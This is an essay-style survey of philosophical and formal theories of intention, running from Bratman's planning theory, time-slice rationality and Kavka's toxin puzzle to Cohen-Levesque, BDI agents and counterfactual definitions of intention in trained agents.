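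Brozzo (2021), in *Against the Distinction Between Intentions for the Future and Intentions for the Present*, argues that there is only one kind of intention. Suppose someone at a meeting intends to raise her arm in ten minutes. When she realises ten minutes have passed, she can express the same intention by saying that she intends to raise her arm now, and it can move her to do so without a second intention taking over. Similarly, if a man wants all day to get to an appointment at three, nobody thinks he needs a separate "desire in action" to make him leave the house.

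Brozzo uses Brian O'Shaughnessy's example of a swimmer to answer the suggestion that the second intention is necessary because it is more detailed. The swimmer decides on Monday to swim the English Channel on Tuesday morning. If her original intention disappeared when she entered the water, she would have no motive to keep going and would join her friends in the boat. So Monday's intention helps sustain her swimming, which an intention in action was supposed to do. If she decides halfway across to use the breaststroke, this new intention settles a question and leads to others, as a prior intention does.

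Brozzo also complains that philosophers mean different things by an intention for the present. Some identify it by when the person forms it, others by what it does or how detailed it is, and these features do not always occur together. In an example of Mele's, Wilma sees a baby leaning out of a fourth-storey window and starts running before she has worked out how to save him. Her intention is already moving her legs, though it is still vague. Brozzo therefore proposes a single kind of intention arranged in a hierarchy. An intention to have a drink stands above an intention to drink champagne, because one can have a drink by drinking champagne. Intentions at any level can guide both planning and movement.

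This is a good objection to positing two kinds of intention, but something still has to change in Ana on Friday morning. Brozzo says that an intention gains its motivating force when the person realises that the time has come, but leaves open exactly how. She would say that the intention Ana formed on Monday, and kept while she slept, becomes active on Friday, whereas Searle would say that it produces another intention, which moves her to act.

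### The climber

All these theories say that mental states cause intentional actions, but Davidson saw that a movement can be caused by the right mental states without being intentional. He imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This thought so unnerves him that his hand loosens and the other man falls. The climber's belief and desire gave him a reason to let go and caused his hand to open, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this deviant causation.

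Davidson took from Bennett an example in which a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. David Armstrong suggested that to kill someone intentionally, one must bring about the death in roughly the way one had in mind. Davidson was not sure this would solve the pig case, but he thought the climber was a worse problem, because there the causation goes wrong inside the agent. He despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action. He also saw that adding a further desire to loosen the hold would not help, since that desire might cause the movement in the wrong way too.

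Searle's theory handles this case better, because the climber has no intention in action to open his hand. Searle also held that an intention represents itself as causing the action, so a movement that merely happens to match the intention does not satisfy it. But suppose the climber does form an intention to let go now, and forming it horrifies him so much that his hand goes limp. The intention has caused the movement it was about, but the fall still looks like an accident.

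A natural reply is that an intention has to guide a movement as well as set it off. If the climber were letting go on purpose, he would open his fingers further if the rope caught on them, and he could stop if the other man shouted. Guidance takes time and depends on what he would do if things went differently. His intention could still be complete at each instant, as a thermostat's setting is, even though the thermostat needs time to control the temperature. But to find out whether he let go intentionally, we would need to know how his intention was connected to the movement of his hand. Knowing what he wanted and believed just before the man fell would not be enough, because a murderer on the same rope could have wanted and believed the same things.

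## Bratman's planning theory: intention as commitment (from 1984)

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Michael Bratman (1984) argued that we are planning creatures who settle many matters in advance and cannot leave every decision until the time to act. If Ana's intention were only her present judgement of what is best, as Davidson thought, she would have had little use for it on Monday, since she could have waited until Friday morning and judged then. Bratman thought that an account of intention should start with intentions for the future, whereas Anscombe had started with intentional action. Bratman (1987) developed this into the planning theory, on which intentions are elements of partial plans that guide later reasoning and action.

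In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gave two reasons for settling things early. First, deliberation takes time and attention, and Ana would do it badly in a queue at the airport. Second, people need to coordinate with one another and with their own later selves. Because Ana decided on Monday, her colleague can find someone else to have lunch with on Friday, and Ana can look for a hotel while there are still rooms.

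### What Ana's plan does during the week

By Monday Ana has decided to fly to Boston on Friday, but she still has to work out how to get to the airport and where to stay. On Wednesday evening she considers how to get to the airport, a question that matters only because she is going. She rules out the early train because she plans to be at home when the plumber calls at eight. That leaves the bus or a taxi, and she weighs cost against speed. Bratman described prior plans as a framework for this kind of weighing. They determine which options are relevant and filter out those that don't fit.

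When Ana turns down the Friday lunch, her intention rules out an incompatible option, and she does not reconsider the intention itself. On Friday the intention also controls what she does. She may badly want to stay in bed, and she would weigh this desire if she were still deliberating. But she stopped deliberating on Monday, and when she sees that the taxi has arrived, she will normally at least try to leave.

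Ana has these tendencies all week, even when she is working on the budget or asleep. They make up her commitment to the trip, which she treats as settled unless she has reason to reconsider. The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque later turned parts of this account into formal definitions, and Williams has applied Bratman's criteria to language models.

### The norms of planning

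Bratman thought that these roles bring norms with them. A person's intentions should be consistent with one another and with her beliefs, so that she could carry them all out if her beliefs were true. Desires don't have to be consistent in this way. Ana can rationally want both to fly to Boston and to have lunch with her colleague while knowing that she can't do both, but it would be irrational for her to intend both.

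A person's plan can be consistent with her beliefs even if she doesn't believe she will succeed. Bratman gave the example of planning to stop at a bookstore while cycling home, although he knows he is so absent-minded that he may ride straight past. He doesn't believe he will stop, but his plan is consistent with his beliefs because he doesn't believe he won't stop either.

Bratman also thought that one can reasonably try to do two things while knowing that only one of them is possible. In his example, he plays two video games at once, one with each hand. In each game he steers a missile towards a target, with a reward for hitting either one. Both games shut down if he is about to hit both targets, but they are so difficult that it makes sense to try for both anyway. Suppose he hits the left-hand target through skill. He seems to have hit it intentionally. If that means he intended to hit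 it, he must also have intended to hit the right-hand target, since he was trying just as hard to hit that one. He would then have had two intentions that he knew were incompatible. Bratman concluded that he intended something weaker, such as to try for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hugh McCann's objection that this leaves us with too many states resembling intentions. An alternative is to say that Bratman did intend to hit each target, and that good reasons can sometimes outweigh the demand for consistency.

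Plans should also be coherent, meaning that a person settles on the means to her ends by the time she needs to. On Monday, Ana doesn't yet need a plan for getting to the airport. But suppose that late on Thursday she believes she can only get there by taxi and must book it by midnight. If she intends to fly but doesn't intend to book a taxi, her plan is incoherent. She can fix this by booking one or giving up the trip.

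The norm of stability is more complicated, because sometimes people ought to change their minds. If Ana learns that the airline has cancelled every flight on Friday, she has to reconsider, since she cannot rationally intend what she believes to be impossible. If she learns of a good exhibition in Boston, she has no reason to reconsider. But suppose she hears that her favourite quartet is playing at home on Friday night. If she reconsidered, she might slightly prefer the concert, but she would then have to cancel the hotel and undo other arrangements, which could easily outweigh what she gained.

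It can therefore be reasonable for Ana to go to Boston even though she would reasonably have stayed at home if she had reconsidered. Bratman saw this as central to commitment, and complained that Davidson had missed it by treating an intention as "like an interim report". Ana usually can't tell whether reconsidering would be worthwhile without doing much of it, so she has to rely on habit. Bratman held that such habits are reasonable if they can be expected to serve her well enough in the long run, which includes making other people willing to plan with her.

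The source of these norms' authority is harder to explain. If deciding to do something always gave us a new reason to do it, a man who foolishly decided to bet his savings on a horse would have more reason to bet just because he had decided to. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Bratman avoided it by saying that intentions shape which options we consider without adding weight to the intended one. But his appeal to useful habits faces a dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares to a problem for rule-utilitarianism. If the usefulness of a habit gives us a reason for each act that comes from it, bootstrapping returns. If it doesn't, a useful habit may still lead to some irrational acts.

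Some critics, including Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, think that the norms are a myth and that people only have reasons to act in one way or another. On their view, the only reason Ana shouldn't plan a lunch for Friday is that she would have to let her colleague down. Bratman later argued that consistency and coherence also help people govern their own lives, which is valuable in itself. This gives the norms a better foundation, but it probably wouldn't persuade a critic who asks why Ana should care about governing herself when she could just do what she has most reason to do.

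### Two equally good flights

Suppose Ana finds two flights to Boston that leave at about the same time and cost the same. Nothing she wants or believes favours either. She chooses one, and from then on she intends to take it. Bratman thought cases like this show that intentions are not just desires and beliefs, because Ana intends to take one flight even though her reasons for taking each are still evenly balanced.

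They are also a problem for Davidson's view that an intention is an all-out judgement in favour of an action. Ulatowski (2021), in *Future Intentions, Plans, and the Problem of Buridan's Ass*, illustrates this with Bratman's example of a man who can stop at either of two bookstores, but not both, and finds them equally attractive. If intending to go to a store only requires judging it at least as good as the other, he intends to go to both, although he knows he can't. If it requires judging the store better, he intends to go to neither, even after he has made up his mind.

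Eugene Chislenko has replied on Davidson's behalf that a person in this position can drift until one option stands out. This might work for the donkey traditionally stuck between two identical bales of hay, until it happens to be slightly closer to one. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, many choices are between options too different to rank. If Ana were torn between Boston and a week's walking in the hills, ten dollars off the hotel would not settle it, but she could still decide.

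Ulatowski objects that plans don't solve the problem either, since deciding on one of two equal options doesn't show that it was the right one. In his example, Colleen plans to buy a bottle of Pepsi from the left-hand of two rows in a shop's refrigerator, but finds three rows when she arrives. He argues that if she can abandon her plan at that point, it was useless. But Bratman needed only the fact that people can settle on one option, and that doing so affects what they do next. He didn't need to show that the option was right. Ana would lose a good deal if she turned up at the airport without having settled on a flight, even though Colleen loses nothing by choosing again at the refrigerator.

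*Intentions in tension* (Tolvanen, 2019) discusses a similar case from Bratman's 1987 book. A driver going to San Francisco has equally good reasons to take Route 101 and Route 280. She chooses 101, which means turning right at Page Mill Road. When she gets there, her reasons are still evenly balanced, so if only her desires and beliefs mattered, she could just as well take 280. Bratman held that switching would be irrational, given her decision.

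Tolvanen suggests that someone who explains intentions by desires could say that the driver forms a new desire to take 101. That is possible, but the desire would be strange, because it wouldn't arise from 101 seeming better, and once she had it she would stop considering 280. Such a desire would do much of what Bratman said an intention does, which raises the question of whether desires could do the rest.

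### Sinhababu's reply

In *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, Sinhababu (2013) argues that they can. On his account, Ana intends to get to Boston if she wants to get there, believes that a certain situation will arise, and believes that acting in a certain way in that situation would make her arrival more likely. The desire and belief must also be such that, if she believed the situation had arisen, they would cause her to start acting without further practical reasoning. In her case, the situation is the taxi being at the door, and the action is getting into it.

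Bratman had complained that someone whose strongest desire is to go to the library at noon may still be wondering at noon whether to go. Sinhababu's last condition excludes this case, because the person would need to reason further before acting. Sinhababu also explains well why people work out the means to their ends. Desires direct our attention to whatever might help satisfy them, so wanting to be in Boston makes Ana notice the airport bus.

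Sinhababu thinks it needs no special explanation that people usually don't reconsider their intentions, since they don't constantly reconsider their beliefs either. He thinks we should instead explain why they sometimes reconsider when they have learned nothing new. For example, Susie intends to break up with Robert tonight, and she knows exactly how he will plead with her and how blue his eyes are. But when she sees him, she decides that he is worth keeping, even though he steals her money. Sinhababu says that vivid experiences strengthen desires, so Susie's desire for Robert becomes stronger than her desire to keep her money. This is a plausible account of why she changes her mind. But Bratman never claimed that intentions can't give way, and he could add that Susie didn't do what she should have done.

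Sinhababu's explanation of why intentions exclude one another is weaker. He says that when we intend to do something, we usually believe we will do it, and this belief keeps us from making conflicting plans. Ana doesn't plan a lunch for Friday because she expects to be on an aeroplane. But Bratman's forgetful cyclist intends to stop at the bookstore without believing that he will, and it would still be irrational for him to plan to meet a friend across town at that time. Sinhababu could reply that a fairly strong expectation is enough. But then the more forgetful the cyclist gets, the freer he should be to make conflicting plans, which seems wrong.

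Tolvanen also objects that a brief change in a person's desires can interrupt her intention on Sinhababu's account, because the condition about what she would do has to hold for as long as she has the intention. Suppose that on Wednesday night Ana watches a film about a plane crash, and for ten minutes she is so frightened that if she believed the taxi had come, she would stay on the sofa. On Sinhababu's account, she has no intention to fly during those ten minutes and gets it back afterwards without deciding anything. Most people would say that she intended to go all along. Sinhababu could reply that the condition concerns how her desires and beliefs would usually move her, but then whether she has the intention at ten o'clock on Wednesday would depend partly on how she is at other times.

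He claims only that human intentions consist of desires and beliefs, and accepts that other creatures could have intentions made of something else. He and Bratman therefore agree that a state can be an intention because of the role it plays. They disagree about whether desires and beliefs play this role in humans or a distinctive state does.

### A state and the role that identifies it

Bratman explains intentions by what they do over days or weeks, but on his view the intentions themselves are not spread over that time. In a footnote, he says that by a plan he means the state of having one, which is a state of mind like a belief or a desire. Ana is in this state at three on Wednesday morning, even though we recognise it by what it does over a week.

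Similarly, a fuse's role is to protect a circuit by melting when the current gets too high, but the fuse is in the plug all along.

A complete description of Ana at one moment might reveal her intention. The best argument for this is that her dispositions depend on how things are at that moment. An engineer with a full description of the plug could work out that the wire would melt at thirteen amps without waiting for it to melt. Similarly, someone with a full description of Ana and her surroundings, and a perfect knowledge of how brains work, could calculate that she would refuse if her colleague suggested lunch, look for another flight if the airline cancelled hers, and pick up her suitcase if the taxi came. If intending is just being in a state that produces this pattern, that person would have found her intention.

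The best argument on the other side is that a state's role depends on more than what would happen next. An electrician who ran out of proper cable might have used a thin piece of wire that would also melt at thirteen amps. It would behave just like a fuse, but it would be a fault in the wiring, and to tell the difference we need to know why the wire is there. A defective fuse that would not melt is still a fuse. Similarly, a state may be an intention because of what states of that kind normally do, even if it wouldn't do it now. If we calculated forward only a few seconds, we would find that Al, who has forgotten about the corkscrew, would not put it away. If he still intends to, this may be because of facts about his state that go beyond that moment. Bratman also wrote that we understand intentions through a "network of regularities and norms". We can calculate that Ana would refuse lunch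 on Friday, but not that she would be making a mistake if she accepted it while still intending to fly.

Someone who thinks a momentary description is enough can partly answer this. Calculating further ahead would show that Al remembers the corkscrew, and if we already know that a state is an intention, we can work out which norms apply to it. The answer is less convincing for a state that would never play its normal role, because the only evidence that it is an intention may come from its history or from similar states in other people. The argument that a momentary description is enough is therefore strongest when the person's planning is working properly. Even then, the investigator has to know how the brain works and calculate what would happen later.

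### What Monday's decision requires on Friday

Under Bratman's norm of stability, what Ana decided on Monday can matter to what she should do on Friday. Some philosophers reject this. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* distinguishes synchronic requirements, which concern how things ought to be at a time, from diachronic requirements, which concern how they ought to be across time. Stability seems to be diachronic, whereas consistency is synchronic, since Ana violates it at any moment when she intends both to fly and to have lunch.

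Hedden, in *Reasons without Persons*, argues that all the requirements of rationality are synchronic, meaning that they apply only to a person as she is at one time, or a time-slice. This view is called time-slice rationality. Sarah Moss has defended a similar view, mainly about belief. Lenman, in *Reasons without Humans*, identifies a further claim in Hedden's book, that your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes. On this view, Ana on Friday should treat her Monday decision like advice from a friend. She should take it seriously if the friend was well informed, but it does not bind her.

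Hedden's view is about what people ought to intend, not about what intentions are. A time-slice theorist can therefore agree that Ana intended all week to fly, and can also explain most of the stability that Bratman valued. On Wednesday Ana believes that reconsidering would take all evening and upset her arrangements, so her present beliefs and desires give her a reason to leave her plan alone.

The disagreement is clearest when someone can change her mind without penalty. Suppose both airlines let Ana hold a free reservation until Thursday, and every morning she switches from one flight to the other for no reason. At each moment, her intentions are consistent with one another and with her beliefs, so if all requirements are synchronic, she has done nothing irrational. People who accept a norm of stability will say that something is wrong with how her intentions change over the week, though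 not with her intentions at any moment. Her behaviour is odd, but it is hard to say what harm it does unless it keeps her from making other plans.

Partial plans may be a better case for a diachronic requirement. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that we need at least one, to fill in the details of our plans, though it also explores a synchronic alternative. Ana doesn't need to have chosen a hotel by Tuesday, by Wednesday morning or by Wednesday afternoon. If she puts it off until the last minute, she has planned badly, but it is hard to say when she first went wrong. A time-slice theorist could say that at each moment she should have intended to deal with the hotel by some definite time. This would help, but she would still have to keep that intention, and people often put off a task by moving the deadline.

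Bratman had answered the general idea long before Hedden's book. He and the philosopher Edward McClennen both rejected views on which commitment to a plan has "no temporal thickness". Bratman held that if it was reasonable for Ana to form her intention, and has been reasonable since then for her not to reconsider it, it is reasonable for her to act on it on Friday. Whether her action is reasonable can therefore depend on her past. Suppose another woman, Eva, has exactly the same beliefs, desires and intentions on Friday as Ana, but decided to go to Boston because of a horoscope and has since forgotten this. Bratman's argument supports Ana's trip but not Eva's, while Hedden has to judge them alike. Hedden's verdict has some plausibility, because Eva can't do anything on Friday about a mistake that she doesn't remember. But we may still want to say that her trip resulted from bad reasoning,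 even if it is too late to blame her for continuing.

### Holton on resolutions

Temptation is a harder test for both views. Suppose Ana is afraid of flying. On Monday she thinks her trip is well worth it, but she knows that on Friday morning she will start to find persuasive reasons to stay home. In *Reconsidering Resolutions*, Liberman quotes Richard Holton's view that temptation often works "by corrupting one's judgement" and not simply by overcoming it. On Friday Ana may honestly conclude that the trip was never a good idea, rather than think that she ought to go but is too frightened.

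Holton thinks people deal with this by making resolutions. Ana intends to get into the taxi and also not to let her fear change her mind. On Friday it can be rational for her not to reopen the question, even though if she did, she would reasonably decide to stay at home, given how things then seemed to her. As long as she doesn't reconsider, her judgement has not changed.

Holton's *Strength of Will* (2009) distinguishes two principles about forming intentions. According to Strong Link, I should not form an intention if I believe that, if I reconsidered it when the time came, I should rationally revise it. This would rule out Ana's resolution, because she expects that reconsidering on Friday would lead her to stay at home. According to Weak Link, I should not form an intention if I believe that, when the time comes, I should rationally reconsider and revise it. Ana can accept this principle,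 because she thinks that she should not reconsider at all on Friday.

A time-slice theorist can reply that Ana still knows on Friday that fear distorts her judgement. *Time-slice rationality* (2015) proposes that people should defer to the degrees of belief held by those they take to be experts. So Ana could defer to her calmer Monday self, as she might to a calm friend. This works if she remembers that fear makes her a bad judge of flights, but less well if the fear also convinces her that this time is different, as it often does with frightened people. Holton's solution is for her not to start thinking about the flight.

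*Resolution and Resolve* (2023) objects that it is unclear why a further intention not to give in would hold out any better than the intention it is meant to protect. Temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid that any reasons for the extra intention will seem weak beside them. This is a serious objection if Ana has already begun to weigh her reasons. If she picks up her suitcase and walks to the taxi while thinking about something else, she doesn't need reasons that seem stronger than the temptation. Whether people can reliably do this is a question for psychology, and telling oneself not to think about a plane crash doesn't always work.

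### The toxin puzzle

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagined an eccentric billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you have the intention, the money will be in your account in the morning, and you don't have to drink the toxin to keep it. Most people would accept a day of illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. The puzzle is whether you can intend to drink the toxin when you know this in advance.

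Kavka thought that you couldn't intend to drink the toxin if you were rational. He concluded that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting, so a reward for merely having the intention doesn't help. If intending were saying something to yourself, you could watch the clock and say it at midnight. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* concludes, more specifically, that you can't intend to do something if you believe that, when the time comes, you will have no motivating reason that could explain your doing it intentionally.

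McClennen disagreed. He thought a resolute person could form the intention at midnight and then drink the toxin because she had a policy of sticking to her plans. Such a policy would make her a million dollars richer. He also argued that Bratman should agree, since Bratman had defended stable intentions on the grounds that they help with coordination, and here a person needs to coordinate with herself the next day.

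Bratman replied that habits of not reconsidering are for cases in which it isn't obvious what reconsidering would show. That afternoon, you would obviously do better not to drink, so you have to reconsider unless you have a special reason to distrust your own judgement. Drinking anyway, because sticking to plans is generally useful, would be like what J. J. C. Smart called rule-worship, which is keeping to a rule adopted for its good results even when you can see that the results will be bad. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, also rejects David Gauthier's argument that drinking is rational because the intention to drink is. Bratman suspected that McClennen's policy might still suit an artificial planner, because its designer could build in whatever habits worked best overall.

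The time-slice theorist agrees with Bratman that you shouldn't drink the toxin, since all your desires and beliefs that afternoon count against it. The puzzle doesn't decide between them, but it is evidence against any norm of stability that would require you to drink just because you had intended to. It doesn't show that Ana was wrong to make her resolution. On Monday she thinks that she will be wrong about the flight on Friday, so she has the special reason to distrust her later judgement that Bratman allowed for. You have no such reason in the toxin case, because at midnight you already agree with what you will think the next afternoon.

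The billionaire also has to find out what you intend at midnight. Wapner (2024) points out that Kavka assumed a perfectly accurate test, whereas current lie detection is an estimated 70 to 80% accurate for both truthful statements and lies. In McClennen's version, a "brain-mind machine" also checks whether you have the capacity to carry out your plan. It would have to establish at midnight what you would do the next afternoon with a million dollars already in the bank. If it checked only whether you were thinking "I will drink it", the billionaire would end up paying people who had practised that thought but did not intend to drink the toxin.

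## Formal definitions of intention and what each asks an observer to check (1990–2024)

Kavka's billionaire had to decide what his machine should look for before he could build it. Computer scientists had a similar problem in the 1980s, when they began to design programs that make plans and keep to them. To prove that a program keeps to its plans, they needed a precise definition of "keeping to a plan". Cohen and Levesque gave one in formal logic in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990). They meant it as a specification for artificial agents and as an approximation to a theory of human action.

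### Persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque built intention out of beliefs, goals and time. In their logic, a possible world is a whole course of events, past and future. An agent believes whatever is true in all the courses of events that it regards as possible, and has as a goal whatever is true in all those it has chosen to aim for. Their central idea was the persistent goal. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, a master's thesis, gives the definition in symbols. With B(p) for "the agent believes that p", G(p) for "the agent has the goal that p" and P(p) for "the agent has a persistent goal that p", it comes to:

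P(p) ≡ G(LATER p) ∧ B(¬p) ∧ BEFORE(B(p) ∨ B(□¬p), ¬G(LATER p))

The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not", and □ means "from now on". LATER p means that p is false now but will become true. BEFORE(q, r) means that if r ever becomes true, q will have become true by then. So an agent has a persistent goal that p if it wants p to become true later, believes p is false now, and will keep this goal at least until it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true.

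On Tuesday, Ana has the goal of being in Boston later and knows she isn't there yet. As things turn out, she keeps the goal until her plane lands on Friday and she believes she has arrived. She therefore has a persistent goal on Tuesday.

A persistent goal is not yet an intention, because Ana could have the persistent goal that her brother find a job without planning to do anything about it. Cohen and Levesque defined intending to do an action a as a persistent goal of a special kind:

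INTEND(a) ≡ P(DONE(B(HAPPENS a)?; a))

The question mark marks a condition that must hold at that point, and the semicolon means "followed by". To intend a is to have the persistent goal of having just done a, after believing one was about to do it. The belief requirement rules out lucky accidents. If Ana boards a plane that she thinks is going to Chicago and it lands in Boston, she has flown to Boston, but she has not done what she was committed to doing. A longer definition covers an agent that intends a result, such as having a new server running, before it has decided on the steps.

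### How Thursday can change what was true on Tuesday

The last clause in the definition of a persistent goal is Cohen and Levesque's version of the stability that Bratman had described, and it is the only clause about the future. Suppose that at noon on Tuesday another woman, Nora, is physically identical to Ana and has the same goal and beliefs. On Thursday a roof tile hits Nora on the head and she loses all interest in Boston, without ever having believed that she had got there or that she never would. By the definition, Ana had a persistent goal on Tuesday and Nora did not. A scan of the two women at noon on Tuesday would have given the same result, so no examination of either woman at that time could have shown whether she met the definition.

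Even if a complete description of the world on Tuesday, including the roof, would have been enough to forecast what was going to happen, that forecast would depend on the tile as well as on Nora.

An observer who waits can better test whether someone has a persistent goal. If Nora drops the goal without either of the two beliefs, that refutes the claim that she had a persistent goal. If Ana still has the goal when she comes to believe she is in Boston, that confirms the claim about her. Until then the matter is open, even for Ana. As Creel points out, agents need not be aware of the last clause, so they can be wrong about their own commitments.

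This is a strong form of what Steward calls temporal holism. It is odd because whether Ana intends to go depends only on what happens later, not on her decision on Monday. The definition also conflicts with how people talk. If Ana had cancelled on Thursday to hear her favourite quartet, her husband would have said that she had intended to go and then changed her mind, but by this definition she would never have intended to go.

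Cohen and Levesque called the commitment described so far fanatical, and partly answered the problem by defining a relativized commitment, which an agent may drop when it comes to believe that a specified condition holds. Ana's condition might be that she has something better to do on Friday, and then she can cancel for the quartet and still have intended to go. This doesn't help with Nora, or with people who forget. Mele's Al remembered his corkscrew within a minute. If he had never thought of it again, it would still be natural to say that he had intended to put it away, and I can't see how to list every way of forgetting as a condition of his goal.

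### Helmut Kohl on Mount Everest

The computer scientist Munindar Singh found other faults, including one that comes from the same clause. Cohen and Levesque assumed that no agent pursues a goal forever. Singh imagined having the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, should be on top of Mount Everest. Suppose that Singh never comes to believe that this will never happen, and that he is right whenever he believes Kohl is up there. The assumption implies that Singh will one day drop the goal. The last clause requires him first to believe either that Kohl is on the summit or that he never will be. Since Singh never believes the second, he must come to believe the first, and since that belief is always right, Kohl will be on the summit even if neither man has tried to get him there.

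The reasoning is valid, and a defender could say that it only shows how rarely all these conditions hold together. But a theory of intention should explain how agents achieve goals through what they do, and here Kohl reaches the summit without anybody acting to bring that about. The last clause is a statement about the future, though it looks like a rule that the agent follows. Combined with a second statement about the future, it constrains what can happen in the world.

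Singh's other objections concern ordinary planning. An agent with a persistent goal must believe that the goal has not yet been achieved. A lumberjack who has just swung his axe knows that he has, so he cannot intend to swing it again straight away. The definition also makes it hard to pursue two projects at once. An agent that intends a series of actions aims to have believed, just beforehand, that the whole series was about to happen. So Ana could not intend both to finish her budget and to pack without knowing in advance how she would interleave the steps.

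Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007) tried to repair the theory. They tied each intended action to an outcome, so the lumberjack intends a deeper cut with each stroke. They also distinguished a weak intention, which is a persistent goal of personally bringing something about, from a strong one, which adds the belief that a particular action is about to achieve it. Ana can have several weak intentions without a timetable. To keep Kohl off the mountain, they assumed agents do not put things off forever, so an agent with a persistent goal will eventually form a strong intention to achieve it, unless the agent first comes to believe it can't.

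These repairs deal with Singh's cases, but both kinds of intention still include a persistent goal, so whether Nora intended anything on Tuesday still depends on her accident on Thursday. Three years earlier, Herzig and Longin's *C&L intention revisited* had rebuilt the theory in a simpler logic and identified conditions under which an agent's goals of achieving something persist.

### Intentions that a programmer can look up

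Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, took commitment to the future out of the definition, so what an agent does later makes no difference to whether it intends something now. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, and they treated intention as a third basic attitude instead of building it from the other two. Their possible worlds are trees that branch wherever the agent has a choice. At any time, some of these trees represent the futures the agent has committed itself to trying to bring about, and the agent intends whatever is true in all of them at that time.

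How long an intention lasts depends on what Rao and Georgeff called a commitment strategy. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up if it no longer believes that success is possible. In their notation, a single-minded agent satisfies:

INTEND(inevitable ◇p) → inevitable(INTEND(inevitable ◇p) U (BEL(p) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇p)))

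Here BEL means "the agent believes that", ◇ means "at some time", U means "until", "inevitable" means "on every branch", and "optional" means "on at least one branch". An open-minded agent gives up its intention when the outcome is no longer among its goals, even if the outcome could still be achieved.

If a storm closes every route to Boston, a blindly committed Ana will still intend to be there on Friday, while a single-minded Ana will drop the intention. If the flights are running but she no longer wants to go because of the quartet, a single-minded Ana will go anyway and an open-minded Ana will stay at home. None of these strategies covers Bratman's point that it can be reasonable not to reconsider at all, and Rao and Georgeff left reconsideration for later work.

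Their theory gives a more natural account of Nora. On Tuesday she intended to go to Boston, and by Thursday she had lost the intention. The way she lost it shows that she was neither blindly committed nor single-minded, though she may have been open-minded, since she no longer had the goal. Her type of commitment describes what sort of agent she is and doesn't affect whether she had the intention on Tuesday.

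Rao and Georgeff also thought their theory handled side effects better than Cohen and Levesque's. A woman who intends to have a tooth filled may be sure that it will hurt without intending the pain. They objected that Cohen and Levesque could avoid concluding that she intends the pain only if she stopped believing, at some point, that fillings hurt. In Rao and Georgeff's theory she can be certain of the pain forever without intending it, because the futures she is committed to may include one in which the filling is painless. But their logic has the awkward consequence that every agent intends all logical truths. Konolige and Pollack (1993), in *A Representationalist Theory of Intention*, argued that representing the agent's cognitive state directly would be simpler than using this kind of logic.

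Programmers had already been doing something similar. Rao and Georgeff's *BDI Agents* (1995) describes programs that keep beliefs, desires and intentions in separate data structures. On each cycle of its loop, such a program reads the latest events, generates options, adds the ones it selects to its intentions, and carries out an action if one is due. It then deletes the intentions it has fulfilled or can no longer fulfil.

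They applied this design to air traffic at Sydney airport, where the system was being tested on live radar data. Each arriving aircraft had its own software agent, and another agent worked out the landing order. This sequencing agent was single-minded, meaning that it kept to its schedule until it believed that all the planes had landed in order, or stopped believing that the next plane could arrive at its assigned time. Under classical decision theory, any change in the wind would have been a reason to recompute the whole sequence.

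A programmer can look up what such an agent intends at 10.15. In the practical versions, each intention is a stack of plans, with smaller plans serving larger ones. If Ana worked this way, one stack might contain getting to Boston, getting to the airport and booking a taxi. The program can also suspend a stack until some condition arises. A suspended stack is clearly a standing state, since all of it is in memory while the agent isn't acting on it.

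But the stack is an intention only because of what the loop does with it. A copy in a log file would contain the same text but would not be an intention, because nothing would act on it. So an observer who wants to read an intention from memory has to know how the program uses that part of memory. Rao and Georgeff also noted that a system can fit their theory without a separate structure for each attitude. They chose separate structures partly because these make a system easier to build, check and maintain. Their programs show that an intention can be a stored state that someone can read at a moment, but not that all intentions are like this.

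### Would the agent have acted differently?

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) wanted a definition of intention that would apply to trained neural networks, whose designers don't give them a list of intentions. They based it on the reasons behind a system's choices. Their definition covers the intention with which an agent acts, not future-directed intention, so it doesn't apply to Ana at three in the morning, when she isn't doing anything.

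Their basic idea is that an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had it also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He would not want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he still would if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would destroy it.

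Sometimes several outcomes matter together. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and no one of these would be enough by itself. Giving also puts her on a mailing list. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a smallest set of outcomes that would remove her reason for giving if they were guaranteed. The mailing list never belongs to such a set, because one can always leave it out. In symbols, if the agent follows policy π, the test is whether there is an alternative π′ and a set of outcomes Y such that:

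E(U | π) ≤ E(U | π′, with Y fixed as π would have made it)

E(U) is the agent's expected payoff. Y must contain no more outcomes than necessary, and the test must fix them in no more circumstances than necessary.

In a variation on another of their examples, a program recommends videos to users, half of whom like comedy and half drama, but it cannot distinguish the two groups. Users watch a video if it suits their taste or is addictive. The program gets 1 point when a user watches and 0 otherwise, and an addictive video costs it 0.1 in licence fees. Its expected score is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 if it always shows addictive videos and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 if it always shows comedy, so it shows addictive videos.

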